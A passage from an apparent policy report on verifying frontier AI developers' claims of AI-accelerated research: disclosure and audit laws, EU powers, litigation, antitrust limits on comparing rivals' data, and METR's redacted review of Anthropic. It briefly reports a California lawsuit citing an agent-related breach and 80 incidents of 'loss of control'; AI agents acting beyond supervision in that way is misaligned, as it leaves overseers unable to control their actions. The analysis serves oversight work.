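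From 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors, but only from auditing the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of an acceleration claim would probably fall outside it. Where the law applies, the audit report must disclose any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This helps detection because a developer that withholds its job log can't then present the audit as complete. But the report goes to the developer, and the law doesn't make it public.

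AB 1405 does less for confidentiality. Earlier drafts, summarised on the same CalMatters page, barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but the final text dropped that rule. Accountants remain subject to their profession's own code, while other auditors have only the confidentiality duties they accept by contract. Auditors must also keep the documents that support their findings for at least ten years, which prolongs the risk of theft. The final law bars an individual from seeking a job with the developer during the audit but does not stop them from joining a competitor afterwards, so developers will have to cover that in their contracts.

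Illinois' SB 315 creates the only real right of access for auditors in the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that a developer in Illinois must give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer can't refuse on the grounds that the material is secret. It also can't choose an auditor in which it has a financial interest, or make payment depend on the result.

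The developer has more control after the audit. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, it has 30 days after receiving the audit report to post a summary and a redacted copy, and it sends the redacted report to the state's attorney general and emergency-management agency. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. Because the developer redacts the report after the auditor has finished, the next year's auditor may be the first independent person able to question the redactions.

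The Illinois audit is also narrower than "all materials" suggests. Skadden describes it as an audit of the developer's compliance with the law and of its internal controls for compliance. The law doesn't require the auditor to check whether an acceleration claim is true. An auditor could still reach compute and experiment records, because developers must comply with their own published safety frameworks. The framework a developer publishes in Illinois might include a threshold for the pace of AI progress, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does. If the developer reports that its models fall below that threshold, the auditor has a reason to ask for the evidence. But the developer writes the threshold, and a vaguer one would give the auditor less reason to ask.

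New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three states' laws very similar in scope and substance, with Illinois' audit provisions the main exception. New York's law will therefore add another set of published safety documents without giving auditors any right to inspect the records behind them.

Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill before the House of Representatives, so it does not require developers to show their records to anyone.

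None of these state laws specifically requires a developer to hand over its compute allocation, staffing records or experiment logs. In California and New York, the developer in the 15-cell example that reported 15% internal inference everywhere could withhold the evidence of the mislabelled cell. It could also do so in Illinois, unless its own safety framework made the figure relevant.

### What the European Commission may demand

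The EU's AI Act gives officials stronger powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 53, a developer must prepare technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. Annex XI lists the required contents, which include the computing power used to train the model, the training time and the energy consumption. The list covers the total compute for one model, but not how the developer divides its compute among experiments, internal inference and customers, or how its staff spend their time.

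Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer for any additional information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model, including its source code. The Act does not list trade secrecy as a reason to refuse the Commission. Of the rules discussed here, the closest to a penalty for misreporting to an auditor applies to Article 91 requests. A developer that replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

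Article 78 requires officials, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that are strictly necessary for their task, and must keep the data secure and delete them when they are no longer needed. These duties resemble those in a good confidentiality agreement, but the developer can't negotiate them. The Commission can ask for the unredacted document, so it doesn't need to check redactions.

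The word "necessary" also limits the Commission, which must connect each request to a duty in the Act. The Act doesn't require developers to describe the pace of their research accurately, so a request for experiment logs made only to check a figure in a press release would probably fail. Such a request could succeed if the Commission were investigating, for example, whether a developer had assessed the risk of losing control of its research agents. The Act's preamble also excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether an unreleased research model fits that description.

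### Leaks through public-records requests

Once a US federal agency holds a record, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, including journalists and competitors. Companies do use the Act to learn about each other. Its fourth exemption lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from somebody else.

The Supreme Court interpreted this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food-stamp payments. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy, so the shops' figures stayed secret. Monthly compute figures for each research programme would have a good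 claim to the same treatment, particularly if the agency had promised confidentiality in writing.

Federal agencies must also generally warn a company before they release records that it has marked as confidential, and the company can sue to stop them. A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without legal authority commits a crime. In California, SB 53 exempts the internal-use summaries, incident reports and employees' reports from the state's public-records law, and requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The EU has a comparable exception for commercial interests, but it does not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

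A developer overstates the danger if it cites freedom-of-information requests as a reason to show officials nothing. Some risk remains, because officials can misapply an exemption and a court can read it narrowly. The exemptions also don't protect records from hackers. One precaution is to let officials read the records on the developer's premises without taking copies, since freedom-of-information law generally reaches only documents that an agency has obtained. Illinois sends its officials only the redacted report, which has a similar effect, but the officials then can't tell whether the redactions were justified.

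### xAI and forced publication

A developer can also challenge a disclosure law itself under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. A trade secret can count as property.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides to register them for sale. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed protection for data that companies marked as trade secrets, and the Supreme Court held that disclosing data from those years could amount to a taking. After 1978 the law explicitly allowed disclosure, so Monsanto could no longer reasonably expect secrecy for data it chose to submit, and it lost that part of the case. However, warning companies in advance does not always make a disclosure law valid. In 2002 a federal appeals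 court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand for possible publication.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a similar challenge against California at the end of 2025. Its target was AB 2013, which makes developers of generative AI post documentation about their training data on their websites. xAI argued that this would take its trade secrets and also compel it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, partly because it had described its alleged secrets in general terms and had not identified what was valuable about its particular datasets.

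The ruling was preliminary and did not settle whether AB 2013 takes property. But it suggests that courts will expect a company to explain what its secret is before they protect it. A developer that refuses to show an auditor "commercially sensitive" records should be ready to do the same.

Even a final victory for xAI against AB 2013 would not necessarily threaten confidential audits. AB 2013 requires publication, whereas information disclosed to an auditor bound to confidentiality stays secret. A legislature worried about a takings claim could require developers to disclose trade secrets to such an auditor, with only the auditor's conclusion made public.

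### Investigators and courts

Investigators and litigants can obtain records that no disclosure law covers. As Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed in September that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry. The FTC enforces American consumer-protection and competition law. It can issue a civil investigative demand, an order to produce documents, answer written questions or testify. A company can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand, and if the company still refuses, the FTC can go to court. Trade secrecy alone is not sufficient grounds to refuse, but the FTC's governing statute bars it from publishing trade secrets and exempts material it obtains through compulsory process from freedom-of-information requests.

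Compute and experiment logs could become relevant if the FTC suspected that a developer had deceived consumers with an acceleration claim. Such a case would be unusual because the agency would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that affected their choices, and few people choose a chatbot based on how its developer divides up its research. Investors care more about such claims, but false statements to investors are mainly a matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

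California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state still has to prove these allegations, and its lawyers might ask who supervised the agents, how many people worked on safety and which experiments ran without review. The lawsuit gives the state a way to demand the staffing and experiment records that would answer those questions. By contrast, SB 53's reporting rule had produced no information about the Hugging Face breach, according to Goyal and colleagues, because the law defines a reportable incident too narrowly.

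California recognises a trade-secret privilege in court, except where it would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work an injustice. A company claiming the privilege must first show that the record is a trade secret. The other side must then show specifically why it needs the record to prove or defend its case. If the other side succeeds, the company can still argue that a protective order would not keep the secret safe enough.

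A *protective order* is a court's instruction about who may read confidential evidence and how. The parties often agree on several levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, commonly called "attorneys' eyes only", the opponent's outside lawyers and approved experts can read a document but the opponent's own managers can't. To see very sensitive material, the lawyers and experts may have to visit a secure room and use a computer without an internet connection. OpenAI agreed to such an arrangement in 2024 for lawyers who wanted to inspect its training data on behalf of authors suing it for copyright infringement. Anyone who breaks the order can be punished for contempt of court.

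Courts have also had to consider what readers will remember. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a software company's in-house lawyer from seeing a competitor's trade secrets. The lawyer advised his employer on matters such as contracts and marketing, and would have found it hard to ignore what he had learned. In the OpenAI case, the opponent is a state rather than a rival, so its lawyers are less of a concern. The outside experts it hires might be a greater concern, since they could later work for a rival.

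Litigation therefore gives outsiders deeper access than any of the state laws, while keeping the secrets protected. But it is slow, expensive and available only to someone with a legal claim, and the people who see the records may use what they learn only for the case. If the case reaches trial, the judge may allow some of the evidence to become public. If the parties settle first, the lawyers who read the logs usually have to return or destroy them and can't tell anyone whether the developer's figures were true.

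## Does competition law limit the sharing of data between developers?

A lawsuit usually opens one company's records, which may show no sign of a problem on their own. Suppose a developer reports that AI leads a quarter of its research and that internal inference takes 15% of its compute. Outsiders don't know how much compute that much AI-led work should need, so the two figures look compatible. But if four rivals with similar shares of AI-led research each report about 30% for internal inference, the auditor has good reason to reopen the first developer's job log. The developer may have a more efficient model, or its engineers may have recorded AI agents' work as training.

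For this comparison, the auditor needs recent, detailed records from competing companies. Competition authorities are wary of rivals exchanging such records. Most of the legal risk depends on whether the companies see each other's data, which they don't need to do for this comparison.

### Why exchanges between rivals are suspect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty also covers "concerted practices", which are looser forms of coordination. Companies can violate either law without agreeing on a price.

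Suppose two developers are each considering doubling their compute next year, mainly because they fear the other will. If each sees from the other's draft budget that it plans to add only 50%, both can order less without falling behind. Their customers then wait longer for better models, even though neither developer promised to hold back. Sharing salary data has a similar effect, because a company that knows what its rivals pay can avoid offering more than it needs to.

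The danger of sharing data is greatest when the data are current, detailed and traceable to a particular company, and it grows when there are few competitors. In March 2026 a White House official counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He meant this as a sign of healthy competition, but one company's figures are harder to disguise among so few.

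### The American safe harbour and its withdrawal

Until 2023, American companies had a fairly simple recipe for sharing data. The FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ) published it in 1996 for health care, and lawyers in other industries relied on it too. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if it met these conditions:

- A third party managed the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
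- At least five providers contributed to each statistic, none accounted for more than 25% of it by weight, and readers could not identify anyone's figures.

Five AI developers would just meet the minimum number, but they could exceed the 25% limit. If one of them owned 40% of the group's compute, it would account for 40% of any published total. A simple average of the five companies' internal-inference percentages would meet the limit, because each company would have a weight of 20%, although each could still use its own figure to calculate the average of the other four.

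The DOJ withdrew the health-care statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "antitrust safety zones", according to the law firm Pillsbury. In February 2026 the FTC and the DOJ asked the public what new guidance should cover, listing data sharing and labour collaborations as possible topics. The newsletter writer aicentral reports in *The "Safety" Cartel* that comments closed in May and that the agencies had issued no replacement.

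The agencies no longer assure companies that they will normally leave alone surveys that meet the old conditions, but this change did not make such surveys illegal. American courts generally judge exchanges of information by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits, and meeting the old conditions still reduces the harm.

Sharing data through a third party does not by itself remove the competition-law risk. Arnold & Porter (2026) describe a case in which plaintiffs accuse turkey producers of exchanging confidential price data through Agri Stats, a benchmarking service, and using it to cut supply and raise prices. The DOJ filed a statement in that case in March 2026 but took no position on who should win. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) covers two appeals-court rulings on pricing software, both of which depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public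 information. It also reports that Britain's competition authority is investigating large hotel chains over suspected information-sharing through a common data provider. These cases don't involve research records, but an auditor who sent every developer a detailed benchmark would be in a similar position to Agri Stats.

### The European Commission's 2023 guidelines

The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, contain no numerical safe harbour for information exchange. Aggregated data are unlikely to raise competition concerns if readers can't work out individual companies' figures. Older data are also safer, but how old they must be depends on the market. A compute split from two model generations ago probably reveals little about a developer's next move, whereas a three-year plan for data centres could still be sensitive in its second year.

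The Commission treats some exchanges of information as restrictions "by object", which means it does not have to prove any actual effect on the market. Its examples include exchanges about current and future production capacity and about a company's intended commercial strategy. A company can also infringe the rules just by accepting a rival's sensitive information, because the Commission presumes a company still active in the market will take account of what it has learned.

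### Compute plans, headcount and pay

Planned compute is the riskiest of the records an auditor might want to compare, because it reveals both strategy and the production capacity of a company that sells access to AI models. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats sharing information about training investment, release timing and the pace of innovation as legally riskier than sharing technical information about threats. An auditor testing an acceleration claim mostly doesn't need plans, since the claim concerns work already done. Even the old three-month delay would have been tolerable, because it would only have postponed an auditor's view of the rise in Anthropic's index between February and August.

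Sharing total headcount carries little risk because rivals can already estimate it. A list of the teams each developer intends to expand is much more sensitive because it shows where it plans to invest.

Sharing pay data raises an additional problem, because companies can compete for workers without selling similar products. A trading firm that recruits machine-learning researchers competes with OpenAI for them, even though it doesn't sell a chatbot. In January 2025 guidelines, the FTC and the DOJ warned that exchanging pay information with competitors for workers can be illegal, even through a third party. In an earlier case, *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee accused 14 oil and petrochemical companies of sharing detailed salary information about managers and technical staff to hold down pay, and a federal appeals court let her claim proceed.

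Each developer could supply only the ratio of 90th-percentile pay to median pay to show how far its best researchers have pulled ahead. A competitor could not work out from a ratio of 3 whether the median researcher earns $300,000 or $600,000.

### How an auditor can compare rivals lawfully

If an auditor examines a developer's records and tells only that developer whether its claim holds, rivals learn nothing. Competition law therefore gives a developer almost no reason to refuse an ordinary audit. The same applies to embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

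The risk arises when the auditor's findings reveal one developer's data to another. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke exchange, with the auditor as the hub. It can happen by accident. If the auditor tells a developer at 15% that it is "15 points below the average of your four peers", the developer learns that the average is 30%. The auditor could instead ask the developer to explain particular entries in its own log, without mentioning the peers.

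Publishing the auditor's findings avoids giving rivals a private advantage, but it can still raise competition concerns because companies can use public statements about future plans to signal to each other. Publishing whether a developer's claim about last quarter was accurate is much safer than publishing developers' budgets for next year. The risk would also rise if the developers jointly hired the auditor and agreed to slow their research whenever the auditor's figures crossed a threshold. Their lawyers would then have to defend an agreement about output, even if the auditor handled the data carefully.

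When several developers' data must be combined, a *clean team* can do this. It is a small group, bound by confidentiality, whose members take no part in the business decisions that the data could influence. Companies planning a merger often use clean teams to compare costs or customers before they are allowed to act as one firm. The team reads the raw figures, and lawyers check its report before anyone else at the companies sees it.

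AI developers would find it awkward to staff such a team from inside, because the people best able to interpret an experiment log are the researchers who choose the next experiments, and the team must exclude them. Outside specialists would be a better choice, provided they don't later advise one of the developers.

A government agency could also collect the data. A company that answers a legal demand isn't making an agreement with its rivals, and the agency can keep individual answers confidential. The US Census Bureau already surveys companies about their R&D spending and staff, and publishes only statistics that don't identify individual companies. But the law restricts those answers to statistical use, so the Bureau could not use them to accuse a particular developer of misreporting. An agency meant to test acceleration claims would need different powers.

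### A real risk or a convenient excuse?

Recent arguments about antitrust and AI safety have mostly concerned a coordinated slowdown rather than auditing. Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, and acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the proposal as a request for an antitrust waiver to let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace.

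Such limits carry real legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could see them as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, even a verified one. A safety motive may not help much, since in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would lead to unsafe work.

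Private lawsuits are also a risk. Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). The subscribers cite the companies' public responses on the day of the essay as evidence of an unlawful agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They accept that each company may slow down on its own. The allegations remain unproven, and public approval of an essay falls short of an agreement, but successful antitrust plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses. Guidance from the agencies would not bind private plaintiffs, although courts might find it persuasive, according to Mondaq.

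Others think the companies are exaggerating. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson compared the request to "moat digging", meaning an exemption would protect the leading companies from challengers. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company doesn't think it needs a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

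The companies' behaviour gives mixed evidence on whether they feel blocked by competition law. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that in mid-September the DOJ's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said that none had asked to, which would be odd if they felt blocked. By 7 October, however, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

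Some evidence also suggests that uncertainty about antitrust law deters useful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that American developers aren't working together to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models, although all of them would benefit. Fear of antitrust law may explain this, but so may distrust between competitors.

Specifying the kind of information shared resolves much of the disagreement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This resembles the exchange of technical cyber-threat data, which the FTC and the DOJ said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow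 exemption for similar subjects, including loss of control over AI systems. Neither the Forum's agreement nor the senators' proposal covers routine compute budgets, headcount or pay.

Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance, and several suggested business review letters, in which the DOJ tells a company whether it expects to challenge a specific plan. A scheme in which an auditor compares several developers and tells each of them nothing about the others would be narrow enough for this procedure. A developer that rejects the scheme on antitrust grounds could be asked why it hasn't applied for a letter.

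### What an auditor loses without the comparison

Comparing developers can remove errors that affect all the auditor's estimates in the same way. For example, an auditor who estimates internal inference from the amount of work that agents do must assume how much compute an hour of agent work uses. If that assumption is wrong, it will push the estimates for all developers in the same direction. Subtracting one developer's gap from another's removes this error.

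Say this shared error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each developer's estimate also has a separate error of 2 points. One developer understates internal inference by 6 points, and the auditor accepts a 5% rate of false alarms. If both errors follow bell curves and the other developers report honestly, the detection power is:

| Developers available for comparison | Detection power |
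|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One | 68% |
| Four | 85% |

An evaluator who may not compare two developers has a 30% chance of catching the misreporting, whether the restriction comes from an overcautious reading of competition law or from a contract that bans work at more than one developer. Comparing the developer with even one peer more than doubles that chance.

The benefit is much smaller if the developers are less alike. With a separate error of 5 points instead of 2, comparison with four peers raises the power only from 21% to 28%. If all five developers understate by the same 6 points, perhaps because they fear the same regulatory threshold, the comparison flags a given developer 5% of the time, no more often than if everyone were honest. The auditor would then do better to check each company alone.

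## What did METR see, and what was blacked out, in its review of Anthropic's pace?

In the autumn of 2026, METR examined a single company, Anthropic, which gave it access to internal research data that METR called unprecedented. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

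### The question and the terms

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than they used to, how much of any increase came from using AI in the research, and whether anything would soon stop the pace from rising further. It measured the pace itself and did not set out to verify a published figure such as the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's staff already used AI for some of their work during the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, so a doubling of the pace since then does not capture the whole difference that AI makes.

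The review ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 140 working days. By comparison, the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's offices had 18 working days between them. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

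Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report, the same broad right that OpenAI had kept in the Hugging Face investigation. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could also state its highest-level conclusions freely.

### What Anthropic handed over

Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data and left a summary. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes that summary at length. The summary covers compute, staffing and experiments, the three kinds of record an auditor would want, as well as the models' performance.

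| Kind of record | What METR received | What the summary doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training-compute metrics in many areas, spending over time on running AI agents, improvements in how fully the chips were used | Job-by-job logs, compute for serving customers |
| Staffing | Headcount, attribution of progress to specific staff, surveys by team of how much AI helped | Pay, hours by activity |
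| Experiments | Past gains in algorithmic and data efficiency, internal documents on research that AI did autonomously, counts of code changes | Run-by-run records, agents' transcripts |
| Model performance | Benchmark scores for unreleased models, sample tasks with rubric answers, forecasts for a future model | The models themselves |

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

Most of these entries look like totals or trends over time, though the redacted description may list more detailed records. The spending on agents comes closest to a record of internal inference. If METR saw it as monthly totals for the company, it could tell that the agents' work was growing, but it could not have found the mislabelled cell in the 15-cell example. The staffing data were more detailed in that they showed which researchers produced which advances. Anthropic shared this record with METR even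 though it would be extremely useful to a recruiter.

METR had limited means of checking that the records were complete. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. The interviews had a wide scope, agreed in advance, that excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It could request records but not search freely for ones that nobody had mentioned.

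Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believed that they knew as much about measuring the acceleration as anyone at the company. Their help probably improved the analysis, but it also meant that the company under review prepared much of the evidence. The summary includes no independent reference point that could have exposed a gap in that evidence.

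### From benchmark scores to "twice as fast"

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}}.$$

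The estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025, according to the report as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Anthropic had recently published lower figures. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from Claude Opus 5.5's system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model), published about six weeks before METR's report. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training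 between July and October.

These unreleased models may help explain why outsiders had seen less acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He says the unreleased models rule that out. Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August, but it had no unreleased models to test.

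The estimate is sensitive to the choice of method and data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. That last figure lies outside the 95% interval around METR's main estimate, because the interval reflects only the scatter in the data under one method.

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the comparison with them would be misleading and 1.9 could be about right.

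A small error in the earlier scores would be enough to change the ratio of later to earlier growth substantially. Suppose Anthropic's best model scored 100 in March 2024, 116 in October 2025 and 135 in October 2026. The score rose by about 10 points a year in the first period and by 19 in the second, so the ratio is 1.9. If the October 2025 score should have been 118.5, the extra 2.5 points would raise the first rate to 11.7 points a year and lower the second to 16.5, reducing the ratio to 1.4.

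The same would happen if Anthropic had a stronger unreleased model in October 2025 and left it out of the data. There is no evidence that it did. METR's data included at least one unreleased model, from 2022, so Anthropic did not supply only models that the public already knew about. But an auditor would need a complete list of training runs to rule out such an omission.

METR bases its overall judgement on more than the index. It estimates that the pace has roughly doubled for "well-specified tasks", but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. All of its alternative estimates are above 1, so the evidence that Anthropic has sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular amount.

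*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes several of the reasons for doubt. AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make an ordinary year look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further very recently, and the models' real-world effects have at times grown faster than AECI.

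METR's staff still disagree about the doubling, though most of those who worked on the project now accept it. METR had reason to expect otherwise, because research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out and AI progress has depended heavily on growing compute. A large acceleration would therefore probably need a remarkable increase in something else.

### How much of the speed-up did AI cause?

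METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It reached this figure partly by ruling out faster growth in training compute, and ETV Bharat quotes it as confident that this did not cause the acceleration. If a developer's training compute quadruples every year, both before and after October 2025, it contributes about as much to one year's progress as to the next, so it can't explain why progress sped up.

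Several possible explanations for the gain remain. METR doesn't mention in its statement the compute that researchers use for experiments, and if that had grown faster, they could have tested more ideas without any help from AI. Better algorithms or data could also explain the gain, but someone would then have to work out whether AI, new staff or existing staff produced them. The headcount and the attribution of advances to individuals should have helped METR do this, but it still explicitly calls its public estimate of AI's share a guess.

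The 80% is easier to interpret as a share of the extra pace. If the pace has doubled, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace. If the pace is only 1.3 times what it was, AI adds 0.24 times the old pace. If it has tripled, AI adds 1.6 times the old pace. AI's contribution could therefore vary more than sixfold even if the 80% were exactly right, and METR calls that share substantially uncertain too. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

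Anthropic's staff believe the effect is much larger. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

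Amdahl's law shows how far apart the two can be. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work twelvefold and the rest not at all, the company moves twice as fast when

$$(1-p) + \frac{p}{12} = \frac{1}{2},$$

which gives *p* of about 55%. So a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. Unfortunately it is also compatible with a company-wide pace of 1.5, if *p* is 36%, or of 3, if *p* is 73%. METR describes the interviews and surveys as consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but they would have been consistent with a wide range of other answers.

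The interviews were more useful on how AI helps. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, experiment compute or new algorithmic ideas. It found no evidence of a significant one. However, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its final view. The details that Anthropic considered too sensitive to share might therefore have changed that view again.

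### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The published version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The redactions that METR and others have described include:

- a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk
- some of the key findings that most influenced those conclusions
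- the detailed description of the data that METR received
- the analysis of various bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz
- more detailed estimates of the acceleration, which NDTV reports that METR could not communicate fully.

The full analysis also estimated how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and algorithms. Anthropic has said it did not want to publish exactly what was driving the acceleration, so this breakdown was probably one of its main concerns. METR adds that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to keep out.

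Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to fit it together, so seeing that evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that the report fails to make the evidence transparent, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

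### McCandlish's defence

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, responded to the report the day it appeared. In his post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he says many of METR's conclusions match his own. He says the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thinks the company made the right decision.

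Both reasons apply strongly to the breakdown of causes. If most of the gain came from a cheaper way to do reinforcement learning, for example, a rival who learned this could move its researchers onto the problem the same week.

The roadmap argument hardly applies to figures that reveal no methods, such as headcount or the growth in spending on agents. Some of these may still be commercially sensitive, but Anthropic describes the redactions in general terms as removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, without distinguishing commercial sensitivity from the roadmap concern.

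Both reasons apply much less to showing the full report to an official bound to secrecy, and both should weaken as the methods age. McCandlish says the company is still weighing the pros and cons, so a later release is possible, but he doesn't mention a date.

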